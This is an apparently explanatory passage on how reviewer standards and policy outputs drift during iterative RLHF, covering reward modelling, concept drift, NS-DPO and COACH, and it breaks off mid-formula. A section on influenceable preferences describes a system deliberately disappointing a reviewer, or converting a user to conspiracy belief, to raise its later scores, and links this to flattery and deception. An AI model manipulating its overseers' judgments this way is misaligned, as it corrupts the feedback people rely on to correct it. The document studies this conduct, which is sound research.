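# Drift in reviewer standards and policy outputs during iterative human-feedback training

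## How human-feedback training works and what can change during it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good output but most people can recognise one, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a readable summary. People score or compare a sample of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the original model is trained to earn higher scores from the reward model. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) then established the training procedure for language models that Lambert (2025) still treats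 as canonical in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last updated in September 2026. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, notably on maths and code problems whose answers a program can check. No program can check whether a memo is good, so training for that kind of work still relies on human judgment or a model's imitation of it.

Developers usually train in repeated rounds, collecting human judgments of the model's outputs, training on them, and then collecting judgments of the new outputs. Training is meant to change the outputs, but over many rounds the reviewers' judgments can change too. Reviewers may come to expect more or look more closely, or different people may replace them. Because the reward model learned from earlier judgments of earlier outputs, a change in either the outputs or the reviewers' judgments can make it inaccurate.

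In a hypothetical example, an agent drafts memos for a supervisor. Each week she reads some of the drafts and either scores them out of ten or picks the better of two, and the next round of training uses her judgments. The drafts average 6 in January and 7.2 in July. The agent may have improved, the supervisor may have become easier to please, or the agent may have improved a great deal while she became harder to please. The published evidence comes mostly from chat answers, summaries, essays and research ideas, and it may not apply directly to a supervisor reviewing her own office's memos.

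### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution that gives a probability to every memo the model might write for a given request. Developers begin each round by drawing drafts from that distribution, often two for the same request.

The supervisor, or whoever else acts as reviewer, then judges them. An *absolute rating* scores or labels one draft, for example as 7 out of 10 or "acceptable". A *pairwise comparison* records which of two drafts is better. A rating requires the reviewer to have a standard in mind, while a comparison produces a winner without one, even when both memos are poor. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Most developers train on comparisons. The usual reason, given in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a practical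 guide to iterated training, is that people often struggle to produce accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the reviewer prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

Next comes the reward model. Its usual form rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons, which assumes that every draft has a hidden score r and that the chance of one draft beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

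P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives draft A a score of 2 and draft B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The supervisor should therefore pick A roughly 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0 she should pick it 50 times, and with a gap of 3, about 95 times. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters to make the supervisor's actual choices as probable as possible. The adjustment widens the gap a little if she picks A and narrows it by more if she picks B, because the predicted chance of B was only 27 in 100.

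The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent chance that the higher-scoring draft is preferred as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. Its scores rank drafts against one another but don't show whether any of them is good enough to send. Dong and colleagues concede that the formula may not capture the full complexity of human preference, but they use it as a useful approximation.

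Now the policy trains. It writes memos, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process would carry the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including kinds of memo that no reviewer has ever seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

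total reward = r(draft) − λ × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it began. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the policy often produces drafts that the starting policy would almost never have written. The number λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Dong and colleagues give the policy that maximises this kind of penalised reward. Its probability for each draft is the starting policy's probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore limits the shift towards higher-reward drafts but does not prevent it. For the two drafts above, with their reward gap of 1, a λ of 1 multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by about 2.7, and a λ of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

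In practice the KL penalty can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an account of early chat-assistant training at the AI company Anthropic. Since their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely exceeded a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems in 2026 still use some version of the penalty.

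The round then repeats. Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons from crowdworkers using their newest models, which they updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. They then trained new reward models and policies on a mix of these comparisons and their existing data. Collecting comparisons from updated models is called *online* data collection, and it keeps supplying the reward model with judgments of the current policy's outputs. *Offline* collection uses a fixed set gathered before training starts.

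A reward model trained in July on a mix of new and old judgments still learns from January's comparisons. That does no harm if the reviewer judges in July as she did in January, and the standard formal accounts assume that she does. Dong and colleagues represent the reviewer as an "oracle", a function that returns a fixed probability of preference for any pair of outputs. Casper and colleagues write a judgment as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x the example and ε random noise. H has no time index. They acknowledge that their framework is a simplification and departs from reality in several ways.

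### When the drafts change and when the labels change

Statisticians have a vocabulary for this, which they developed for prediction problems in general. Write X for a draft and Y for the label it receives. The data that a reward model learns from follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is the distribution of drafts, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of labels the reviewer would give a particular draft. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, defines *covariate shift* as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same, and *concept drift* as a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. Covariate shift occurs if the agent starts writing shorter memos but the supervisor would still mark any given memo as before. Concept drift occurs if she starts marking long memos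 down while the agent's writing stays the same.

These terms are less settled than those definitions suggest. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, which would cover changes in both the supervisor and the agent. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, reports little consensus on terms and counts a change in P(Y | X) as concept drift whether or not P(X) also changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes "pure covariate drift" for cases where only the inputs change. For memos, the *Frouros* definition is the useful one. Under it, concept drift means that the same draft would now receive a different label, whether or not the mix of drafts has changed.

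Covariate shift is built into RLHF. In the formal set-up of *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), the current policy generates the data on which the next reward model trains, so P(X) changes whenever the policy does. P(X) can also change because the supervisor asks for different memos, though formal accounts usually assume a fixed distribution of requests. Concept drift is not built in, and occurs only if the reviewers or their standards change.

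Either change can make a reward model *stale*, that is, inaccurate because the outputs or the reviewers' standards have changed since its data were collected. Suppose that in January the supervisor preferred drafts that ended in a clear recommendation, and the reward model learned to score such drafts highly. The policy then learns to make a bold recommendation in every memo, whether or not the evidence supports it. The reward model scores these memos highly, although the supervisor never judged any like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as a human would judge it, stagnates or falls. This is called *overoptimisation*, training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better outputs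 by the reviewers' judgment. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of the goal.

Ackermann and colleagues analyse overoptimisation as covariate shift and treat the human's preferences as fixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise attributes unreliable reward signals to a policy that changes while the reward model stays fixed, and names regular updating of the reward model as a common remedy. But a reward model can also go stale when the drafts haven't changed. If a new director wants everything on one page and the supervisor adjusts her standards to match, the reward model will still accurately predict the preferences she had in January.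 A chart of the training run would look much the same in both cases, with the reward model's scores holding up while the supervisor's own marks fall.

After covariate shift, January's labels are still accurate, but they apply to the kind of memos that the agent no longer writes. After concept drift, some of those labels no longer match what the supervisor wants, and keeping them in the training mixture pulls the reward model back towards her old preferences.

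### What can lie behind a changed label

If a memo earned a 7 in January and would earn a 6 in July, the simplest explanation is that the supervisor has become stricter, though there could be others. This explanation fits the statistical definition of concept shift well. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a paper on estimating how common a class is in new data, gives the example of a change in the threshold above which a value counts as positive. When the threshold rises, some positive examples become negative even though the examples themselves haven't changed. Standards can also fall, since a supervisor may settle for less after months of weak drafts.

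She may instead have kept the same standard and started reading more closely. Reviewers often miss many errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reviewer who learns where to look for such errors could give much lower marks without changing her idea of a good memo.

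A reviewer may also change how much weight she gives to different qualities. If she cared most about completeness in January and cares most about brevity in July, a long memo that used to beat a short one now loses to it. Lambert asserts that human preferences "constantly drift" and lists how repetitive labelling shifts labellers' preferences among the field's open questions. This makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

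Sometimes the organisation revises its guidelines, and reviewers who follow them start to label differently. This is the easiest of these causes to trace because a revised guideline has a date. Commercial data collection schedules time for similar changes. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer and supplier use the early weeks to narrow the goals and methods, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality.

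The pool of reviewers can also change. Bai and colleagues found early on that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of their data. They did not hold the pool fixed, and they expected that its quality had probably improved during the project. When so few people supply so much of the data, a few arrivals and departures could shift the average label even if no individual reviewer's standards changed.

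Tiredness makes a reviewer less reliable without changing her standard. If the supervisor were asked again after a rest, she would stand by her old judgment. Tiredness still counts formally as concept drift, because it changes the probability of a given label for a given draft. Casper and colleagues list attention decay and time pressure among the sources of reviewer error, and observe that reviewers paid a fixed amount per example have a reason to cut corners. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish this loss of reliability from a change in standards. Suppose the supervisor decides one comparison in five by tossing a coin. Draft A, which she would choose 73 per cent of the time when fresh, now wins about 68 per cent of the time, and a reward model trained on those choices would estimate the gap between the drafts at 0.78 instead of 1. The estimate would be the same if she had come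 to care less about whatever sets A apart. Adding reviewers does not always solve the problem, because their mistakes can be correlated, as Casper and colleagues warn.

### Why an average score does not settle the matter

In real training, the drafts and the reviewers change over the same months, and the average score depends on both. Suppose the supervisor gives the agent's good memos 8 and its weak ones 4. In January the agent writes equal numbers of each, so the average is 6. If four in five memos are good by July and she marks as before, the average rises to 7.2. It also rises to 7.2 if the agent has not improved but she has begun adding 1.2 points to every mark. If the agent has improved but she has begun taking 1.2 points off, the average stays at 6, and a manager who sees only the averages would wrongly conclude that six months of training had no effect.

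Comparisons do not avoid this problem. When both drafts come from the current policy, one always wins, so there is no overall level to track. Developers can compare the new policy with an old one and track the win rate from month to month, but each month's result depends on the reviewers' standards at the time. A rise may mean that the new drafts are better or that the reviewers have come to prefer the new policy's style.

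Bai and colleagues converted win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and found that the scores of their earlier type of model were closer together than in a previous experiment. They thought the main reason was a change in how they sampled the models' answers. They added that the pool of crowdworkers might have changed, or that the crowdworkers might have come to expect more after spending most of their time with better models. Their data could not separate the effects of these three changes. They also cautioned that the apparent success of their weekly retraining may be partly due to better crowdworkers.

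To separate changes in reviewers' standards from changes in the policy's outputs, researchers have to hold one of them fixed. They can show reviewers the same output again in a later period, as a *frozen reference*, so that any difference in its ratings comes from the reviewers. Or they can replace the reviewers with a judge that never changes, so that any difference in ratings comes from the outputs. Ackermann and colleagues describe simulations of this second kind, in which a large reward model stands in for the human. Both methods leave out part of how the two interact in actual training, where reviewers' standards may change because the outputs do.

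## What a moving standard does to ratings and comparisons: formal models

When the supervisor gives a memo 7 out of 10, she compares it with some idea of what a memo should be. Psychologists have long argued that such ideas come partly from the things a person has already judged. If that holds for memos, an agent raises the standard it has to meet as it improves, so its ratings understate its improvement.

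### Where a standard comes from

The classic account is the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964), in which people judge each new thing against a reference that pools the things they have experienced so far. As those things get better, the reference rises and people judge the same object less favorably. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, apply the theory to AI systems and stress that the reference forms across a whole category of products. The supervisor's standard could therefore rise because a colleague showed her memos from a better agent, even if her own agent had not changed.

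Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory of 1965 explains how people assign labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good". It combines two habits. People divide the range between the worst and best examples they know into equal parts, one for each label, and they also try to use every label about equally often. Each judgment is a weighted average of the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, with w as the weight on the range:

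judgment = w × (quality − worst) / (best − worst) + (1 − w) × (share of the other drafts that are worse)

Suppose that in January the supervisor has read five memos, of quality 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The memo of quality 6 lies three quarters of the way from worst to best and is better than three of the other four, so its judgment is 0.75 however range and rank are weighted. By July she has also read four memos of quality 8. The same memo now lies 0.6 of the way up the range and is better than only three of the other eight, a proportion of 0.375. With equal weights, its judgment falls to about 0.49. Helson's theory also predicts a lower judgment. If the reference is a plain average, it rises from 5 to 6.33, and the memo goes from one point above it to a third of a point below.

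In Helson's theory, the standard moves with the level of past experience, and in Parducci's it also moves with the spread. On Parducci's account, one outstanding memo can lower the marks of all the ordinary ones for as long as the reviewer remembers it, because it widens the range she judges them against.

Neither theory guarantees that standards rise. Psychologists also find assimilation, in which people judge an object as closer to its surroundings than it is, so an average memo can get a better mark when it is read among good ones. Raters can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite Filippas and colleagues' (2022) study of an online labour market, where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

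### A bar that both drafts can miss

To turn the idea of a standard into predictions about votes, Chen and colleagues use a threshold model. A reviewer sees drafts A and B, perceives their qualities as q(A) and q(B), and holds a bar r:

- if the larger of q(A) and q(B) is below r, she rejects both;
- otherwise she picks the draft with the higher perceived quality.

They use it to interpret votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Over time, voters more often rejected both answers, even when the models being compared had not changed.

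Such votes don't show whether a reviewer has raised her bar or is reading more closely. If the supervisor raises her bar from 5 to 6, she will reject the same pairs as if she kept it at 5 and noticed flaws worth one more point in every draft. Chen and colleagues call a reviewer "pickier" in either case. Rejections could also rise because of harder requests or a change in the interface, so a rise does not by itself prove that the reviewer has changed.

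Raising the bar can change the win rate between two fixed policies, even though it never changes which of two drafts is better, because pairings in which the supervisor rejects both drafts are not counted. Suppose that a strong policy writes drafts of quality 5 or 8, equally often, and a weak one writes drafts of quality 4 or 6, also equally often. The four possible pairings are equally likely. With a low bar, the strong policy wins all of them except 5 against 6, so its win rate is 75 per cent. At a bar of 5.5, the supervisor rejects both drafts in the pairing of 5 with 4, and the strong policy wins two of the three remaining pairings, or 67 per cent. At a bar of 7, she also rejects both drafts in the pairing of 5 with 6, and the strong policy wins both remaining pairings, or 100 per cent.

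Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays constant only if the comparisons that drop out would have split between the models in the same way as those that remain. They base their prediction of a stable ranking instead on the theory of comparative judgment, which goes back to L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Under this theory, someone choosing between two answers side by side needs no reference in mind, so a drifting reference should have little effect on the choice.

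### Four rounds with a rising standard

A small numerical model shows how far a moving standard can distort a record of ratings. Let the supervisor's mark be

rating = 5 + (quality − standard)

so that a draft exactly at her standard gets a 5. She starts with a standard of 5, and after each round it moves halfway towards the quality she has just seen. The agent's drafts improve by one point a round.

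| Round | True quality | Standard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.75 |

Quality has risen by 3 and the rating by 1.75. The missing 1.25 is the rise in her standard.

If the agent kept improving by a point a round, its rating would level off at 7. The gap between its quality and her standard would approach 2, at which point the standard would rise by half the gap, or one point, each round and keep pace with the agent. A manager looking at the chart would think that progress had stopped. If instead the agent stayed at 8 after round 4, its rating would drop to 5.88 in round 5 and 5.44 in round 6, on its way back to 5. In this model the long-run rating depends only on how fast the agent is improving, not on how good it has become. Psychologists call the general pattern a hedonic treadmill, after a 1971 essay by Brickman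 and Campbell.

The halfway rule is only an illustration. A supervisor whose standard moved a tenth of the way each round would distort four rounds of ratings much less, and a standard taken from a written guideline might not move at all.

### Marking a saved draft again

Suppose she kept a draft of quality 6 from round 2, when she gave it a 6. If she marks it again in round 4, when her standard is 6.25, it gets 4.75. The draft hasn't changed, so the drop of 1.25 measures the rise in her standard. Ratings of new drafts rose by 0.75 between rounds 2 and 4, and adding back the 1.25 gives the true gain over those rounds, 2. To measure the gain over the whole period, she would re-mark a draft saved from round 1. Its rating would fall from 5 to 3.75, and adding that drop of 1.25 to the visible gain of 1.75 gives a true gain of 3.

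The logic is easier to see as a two-by-two design, with old and new drafts as rows and old and new dates as columns.

| | Marked in round 2 | Marked in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from round 2 (quality 6) | 6 | 4.75 |
| Draft from round 4 (quality 8) | 8, had it existed | 6.75 |

The difference down a column is the change in quality, which is 2, because the reviewer's standard is fixed. The difference across a row is the change in the standard, because the draft is fixed. An ordinary training record contains only the diagonal from 6 to 6.75, which combines both changes.

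Nobody can fill the lower-left cell in an ordinary project, because in round 2 the agent had not yet written that memo for the supervisor to mark. The 8 is inferred from the other three cells, assuming that her standard moved equally for both drafts. The 8 would be wrong if she had become stricter only about the faults of the old drafts, or if the marks were bunching at the top of the scale. To test the assumption, researchers can save a weak and a strong draft at the start and have her mark each at both dates. If the marks for the two drafts fall by different amounts, no single correction will work for both.

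The other assumptions are more practical:

- The same people judge at both dates, or new people drawn from the same pool. Otherwise the change in the saved draft's mark includes a change of reviewers.
- The reviewer does not recognise the saved draft. If she remembers giving it a 6, she may give it a 6 again for the sake of consistency.
- She sees it mixed in with current drafts, without a date, and applies the same instructions as before.
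- The request still makes sense. A January memo about a decision that the office took in March may look poor in July because it is out of date.
- There are enough saved drafts to average out chance. If her marks for the same draft vary with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of about 1.4, more than the shift of 1.25 that she is trying to detect. With 50 saved drafts the uncertainty in the average difference falls to about 0.2.

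Having a saved old model write new drafts is less strict, since the requests can change. Chen and colleagues, who rely on unchanged models, recommend fixed pairs of prompt and answer as a firmer anchor. They also recommend that reviewers make a forced choice and separately judge acceptability each time, to record both the ranking and the threshold for acceptability. They warn against correcting for all drift. If the office really needs better memos than it did in January, a score on January's standard shows how much the agent has improved, and the uncorrected score shows whether people are satisfied now.

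### When a comparison cancels the shift

A side-by-side comparison avoids much of this trouble. In round 4 the supervisor's marks for the new and saved drafts are 5 + (8 − 6.25) and 5 + (6 − 6.25). Subtracting the second from the first cancels her standard, 6.25, and leaves a gap of 2. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same subtraction, so if quality is on the formula's scale, the new draft should win about 88 times in 100, whatever her standard is.

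The cancellation fails when the reviewer changes how she weighs different qualities. Suppose a long memo rates 9 for completeness and 3 for brevity, and a short one rates 5 and 8. If completeness counts for 70 per cent and brevity for 30, the long memo scores 7.2 against 5.9 and wins about 79 per cent of comparisons. If the weights change to 40 and 60 per cent, it scores 5.4 against 6.8 and wins only about 20 per cent. Subtracting the same constant from both scores cannot reproduce this reversal.

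It also fails when someone builds the comparison from marks given in different rounds. In round 2 the draft of quality 6 received a 6, and in round 4 the draft of quality 8 received 6.75. Those marks imply a gap of 0.75 instead of 2, and a win rate of 68 per cent instead of 88. If the agent stayed at quality 8, its round 5 mark of 5.88 would put its draft behind the weaker one from round 2. A developer who made training pairs by treating the draft with the higher mark as the preferred one would then train the reward model to prefer the worse draft.

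Comparisons therefore protect against a standard that rises or falls equally for all drafts, provided that the reviewer sees both drafts together. They do not protect against changes in the reviewer's priorities, and to handle those, developers need a method that accounts for the date of each judgment.

### Learning from preferences that drift

The simplest such method is a sliding window, which trains on recent judgments and ignores the rest. Its length is hard to choose. Suppose the supervisor makes 20 comparisons a week between a short and a long memo. For twelve weeks she picks the short one 30 per cent of the time, then a new director arrives, and for the last four weeks she picks it 70 per cent of the time. A 16-week window averages the two periods and estimates her preference for short memos at 40 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points. That estimate is precise but far below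 her current rate of 70 per cent. A four-week window gives 70 per cent on average, with a standard error of 5 points, and a one-week window gives the same average with a standard error of 10. The best window begins when her preference changed, because an earlier start includes outdated judgments and a later one discards useful ones, but the developer usually doesn't know that date.

Discounting judgments by age avoids a sharp cut-off. Each judgment's weight is multiplied by a factor γ (gamma), less than 1, for every period that has passed. With γ at 0.7 a week, the estimate in the example is about 60 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points. This estimate is biased towards her old preference, but it still shows correctly which option she now prefers, and calculating it doesn't require knowing when her preference changed.

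Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, bring age-discounting to language models. They start from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the hidden score of a draft depends on the time t as well as on the draft. They then modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to the training described so far. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons, by treating a draft's gain in probability over the starting policy as its score:

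score(draft) = τ × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

The constant τ plays the same role as λ in the KL penalty. Non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, minimises

loss = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(score(preferred draft) − score(rejected draft))

where the sum runs over all comparisons, t is the date of each one, T is the present, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The loss is large when the policy's scores disagree with the reviewer's choice, and γ^(T − t − 1) makes old disagreements count for less. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 21 periods ago has about 36 per cent of the weight of one from the last period. As γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

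Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the expected reward that the trained policy loses against the best policy for the reviewer's present preferences. They set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B limits the total movement of the preferences over the T periods and d is the number of features that describe a draft. With n comparisons, the regret is then at most of the order of

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

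The proof assumes log-linear policies, a known B, some data from every period, and a starting policy varied enough to cover the kinds of draft that matter. It divides the error into a learning term, caused by limited and noisy labels, and a tracking term, caused by labels that reflect an earlier reviewing standard. Lowering γ reduces the tracking term but increases the learning term.

For a fixed B, the developer needs 16 times as many comparisons to halve the bound. Standard bounds for unchanging preferences shrink with n^(−1/2), so halving them takes only four times as many. The guarantee also depends on the drift slowing down. If preferences keep moving at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to the number of periods and so to n. The bound then rises as more data come in, so it offers no assurance when a supervisor's priorities keep changing in this way.

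Son and colleagues created the drift in all their experiments. In a small synthetic test, they drew 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods and rotated the preferences from one setting to another during the middle third. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window worked best at a length of 33 periods, which covers only the time after the change. Longer windows mixed in conflicting labels, while a window of 10 reached a similar accuracy but needed more training steps. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, γ, with accuracy above 80 per cent for values from 0.5 to 0.97. The formula from the proof gives γ as about 0.94 here.

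They also trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on three altered datasets. In the first, the preferences drifted from survey answers typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO correctly predicted more than 60 per cent of preferences on unseen questions, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignore time, and adding the date to the prompt barely helped. In the second, the labels switched from one reward model to another, and in the third, from a measure of helpfulness to one of safety. NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when most labels had flipped and the switch came late, leaving few examples of the new preference. With little or no drift, it performed about as well as the other methods, so a developer who isn't sure whether reviewers have changed probably loses little by using it.

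Two features make these results better than a developer could expect in practice. For the switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would have to guess. They also measured how often the trained policy scores the preferred answer in an existing pair higher than the other, which does not show whether people would like the answers the policy writes.

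Discounting also assumes that the newest labels are the most valuable, which is wrong if the reviewer is tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy changes while the correct answer to each case stays fixed, as when a radiologist tires over a morning and recovers after lunch. The system uses the accuracy of the expert's recent answers to decide which cases to send her. This works because a diagnosis can be checked. A reviewer's preferences can't be checked in the same way because they are themselves the target, so a run of odd recent choices could reflect fatigue or a new priority. An age-discounted loss would give those choices the most weight in either case.

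### Feedback that measures improvement

In Son and colleagues' work, preferences drift for outside reasons, such as news or a change in who is being asked. In the four-round example, the agent's own improvement moves the standard. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge a learner by a standard that moves as the learner improves.

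In one experiment, online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The workers learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two runs it behaved accordingly. In the third run every dog took the same "alright" route, which was safe but longer than necessary. Workers rated the dog's first step in that run on a scale from −50 (criticism) to 50 (praise). The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good.

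MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = expected value of taking it − expected value of the policy's usual behaviour

If the agent usually writes memos of quality 4, a memo of quality 6 has an advantage of 2. The advantage falls to 0 once the agent usually writes 6s, and to −2 once it usually writes 8s. As the agent improves, the supervisor first praises a memo of quality 6, then stops commenting on it, then criticises it. The dog experiment supports this general idea better than the exact formula. A step that an "alright" dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet workers marked it well below zero, and they were no harsher on a dog that had declined from "good". Some of their feedback seems to have reflected a fixed dislike of the detour.

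One might expect a learner to go astray when the same action earns praise in one month and blame in another. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it need not, with an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

change in θ = learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Subtracting the policy's average value from all the feedback doesn't affect the expected change in the policy, because the action probabilities sum to one. The moving standard cancels here much as it does in a side-by-side comparison. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In practice, the trainer has to estimate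 the learner's usual behaviour by watching it.

The cancellation requires that the learner use each piece of feedback while the policy that earned it is still current. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, instead stores feedback as examples of a fixed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER with COACH on a small wheeled robot, with one of the researchers as trainer. COACH learned all five target behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget. In one test, a rapid burst of rewards had taught the robot to stay still near a ball. When the trainer later gave it one more reward for staying, that reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate of what staying was worth and the robot drove off. A reward model that pools absolute marks across months can make the same mistake when a stricter supervisor gives a good memo a modest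 mark.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH omits the discount factor, which is meant to make later rewards count for less. In tasks with many steps, the algorithm can therefore settle on a policy that is too far-sighted. The omission makes no difference for a memo judged as a single decision. The researchers' corrected version provably converges whether trainers reward immediate results, agreement with a target behaviour, or improvement.

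### Preferences that the system can influence

COACH treats the trainer's changing feedback as information about a fixed goal. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) allow the goal itself to change. They add a variable θ to the usual model of sequential decisions to represent the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and moods). Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

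In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. He rates the first one he sees at −100 but is converted by it, and then rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans over more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average rating after the change would be sufficiently higher than the best available without it, then influencing the person is optimal over a long enough planning horizon.

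So a developer has to decide whether to use the person's judgment from before, during or after the change. The example of the four-round supervisor shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the agent can write memos of quality 8 from the start. It could do so in every round, or it could deliberately write one of quality 5 in round 3, which would lower her standard for round 4 from 7.63 to 6.13. The table gives the total of the four marks for each option under three rules.

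| Standard applied to all four drafts | Drafts of 8, 8, 8, 8 | Drafts of 8, 8, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Her standard in round 1 | 32 | 29 |
| Her standard at the time | 25.6 | 24.1 |
| Her standard in round 4 | 21.5 | 24.5 |

Only the last rule rewards the agent for deliberately disappointing the reviewer. An agent that trains on one memo at a time and has no stake in the next would have no reason to do this under any of the rules.

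Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the planning horizon, though a natural remedy, is only a partial one. It removes strategies that need several steps to work, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harms. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid because users come to distrust it.

If a developer fits a reward model once to a person's original preferences and keeps optimising against it, the system can hold the person to views they would otherwise have outgrown. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in one state can sincerely repeat the preferences that go with that state. Fresh judgments correct a reward model that no longer matches the reviewer, but they can't reveal that the system has shaped the reviewer's preferences in its own favour.

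Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each one either permits influence that people might reject or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if all of the person's possible selves would like it at least as much as inaction. They note that standard RLHF for language models resembles the objective that uses people's final judgments, since reviewers evaluate an answer after it has affected them. They suggest that this may help explain flattery and deception. Their argument is about incentives, and their examples are small constructed cases with known reward functions. These examples prove that each failure is possible but do not show how often it happens with real reviewers.

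Under their definition, a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. If the supervisor marks the saved January memo down in July, her standard has moved. To attribute that change to the agent, researchers would also need to compare her with similar supervisors who had not spent those months reading its drafts.

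## Why a reward model becomes inaccurate as outputs change: formal models

A reward model can become inaccurate even if the supervisor would judge any memo the same way in July as in January. One reason is that training favours drafts that the reward model happens to overrate. The scores can also depend on which drafts she compared, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove that dependence.

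### Selecting overrated drafts

Suppose a reward model scores 100 drafts of equal quality, each with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest is about 2.5 points too high because the draft with the largest positive error gets the top score. The excess is about 1.5 points with 10 drafts and about 3.2 with 1,000.

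Selection still improves the memos if the drafts differ in quality. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the top-scored draft scores about 3.5 points above the average. About half of that is a real difference in quality, and the rest is error.

Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way from a far larger set of possible drafts. As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each draft's starting probability by e^(r/λ). If all the drafts are equally good and the errors in their scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the drafts that this policy writes are overrated on average by

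σ² / λ

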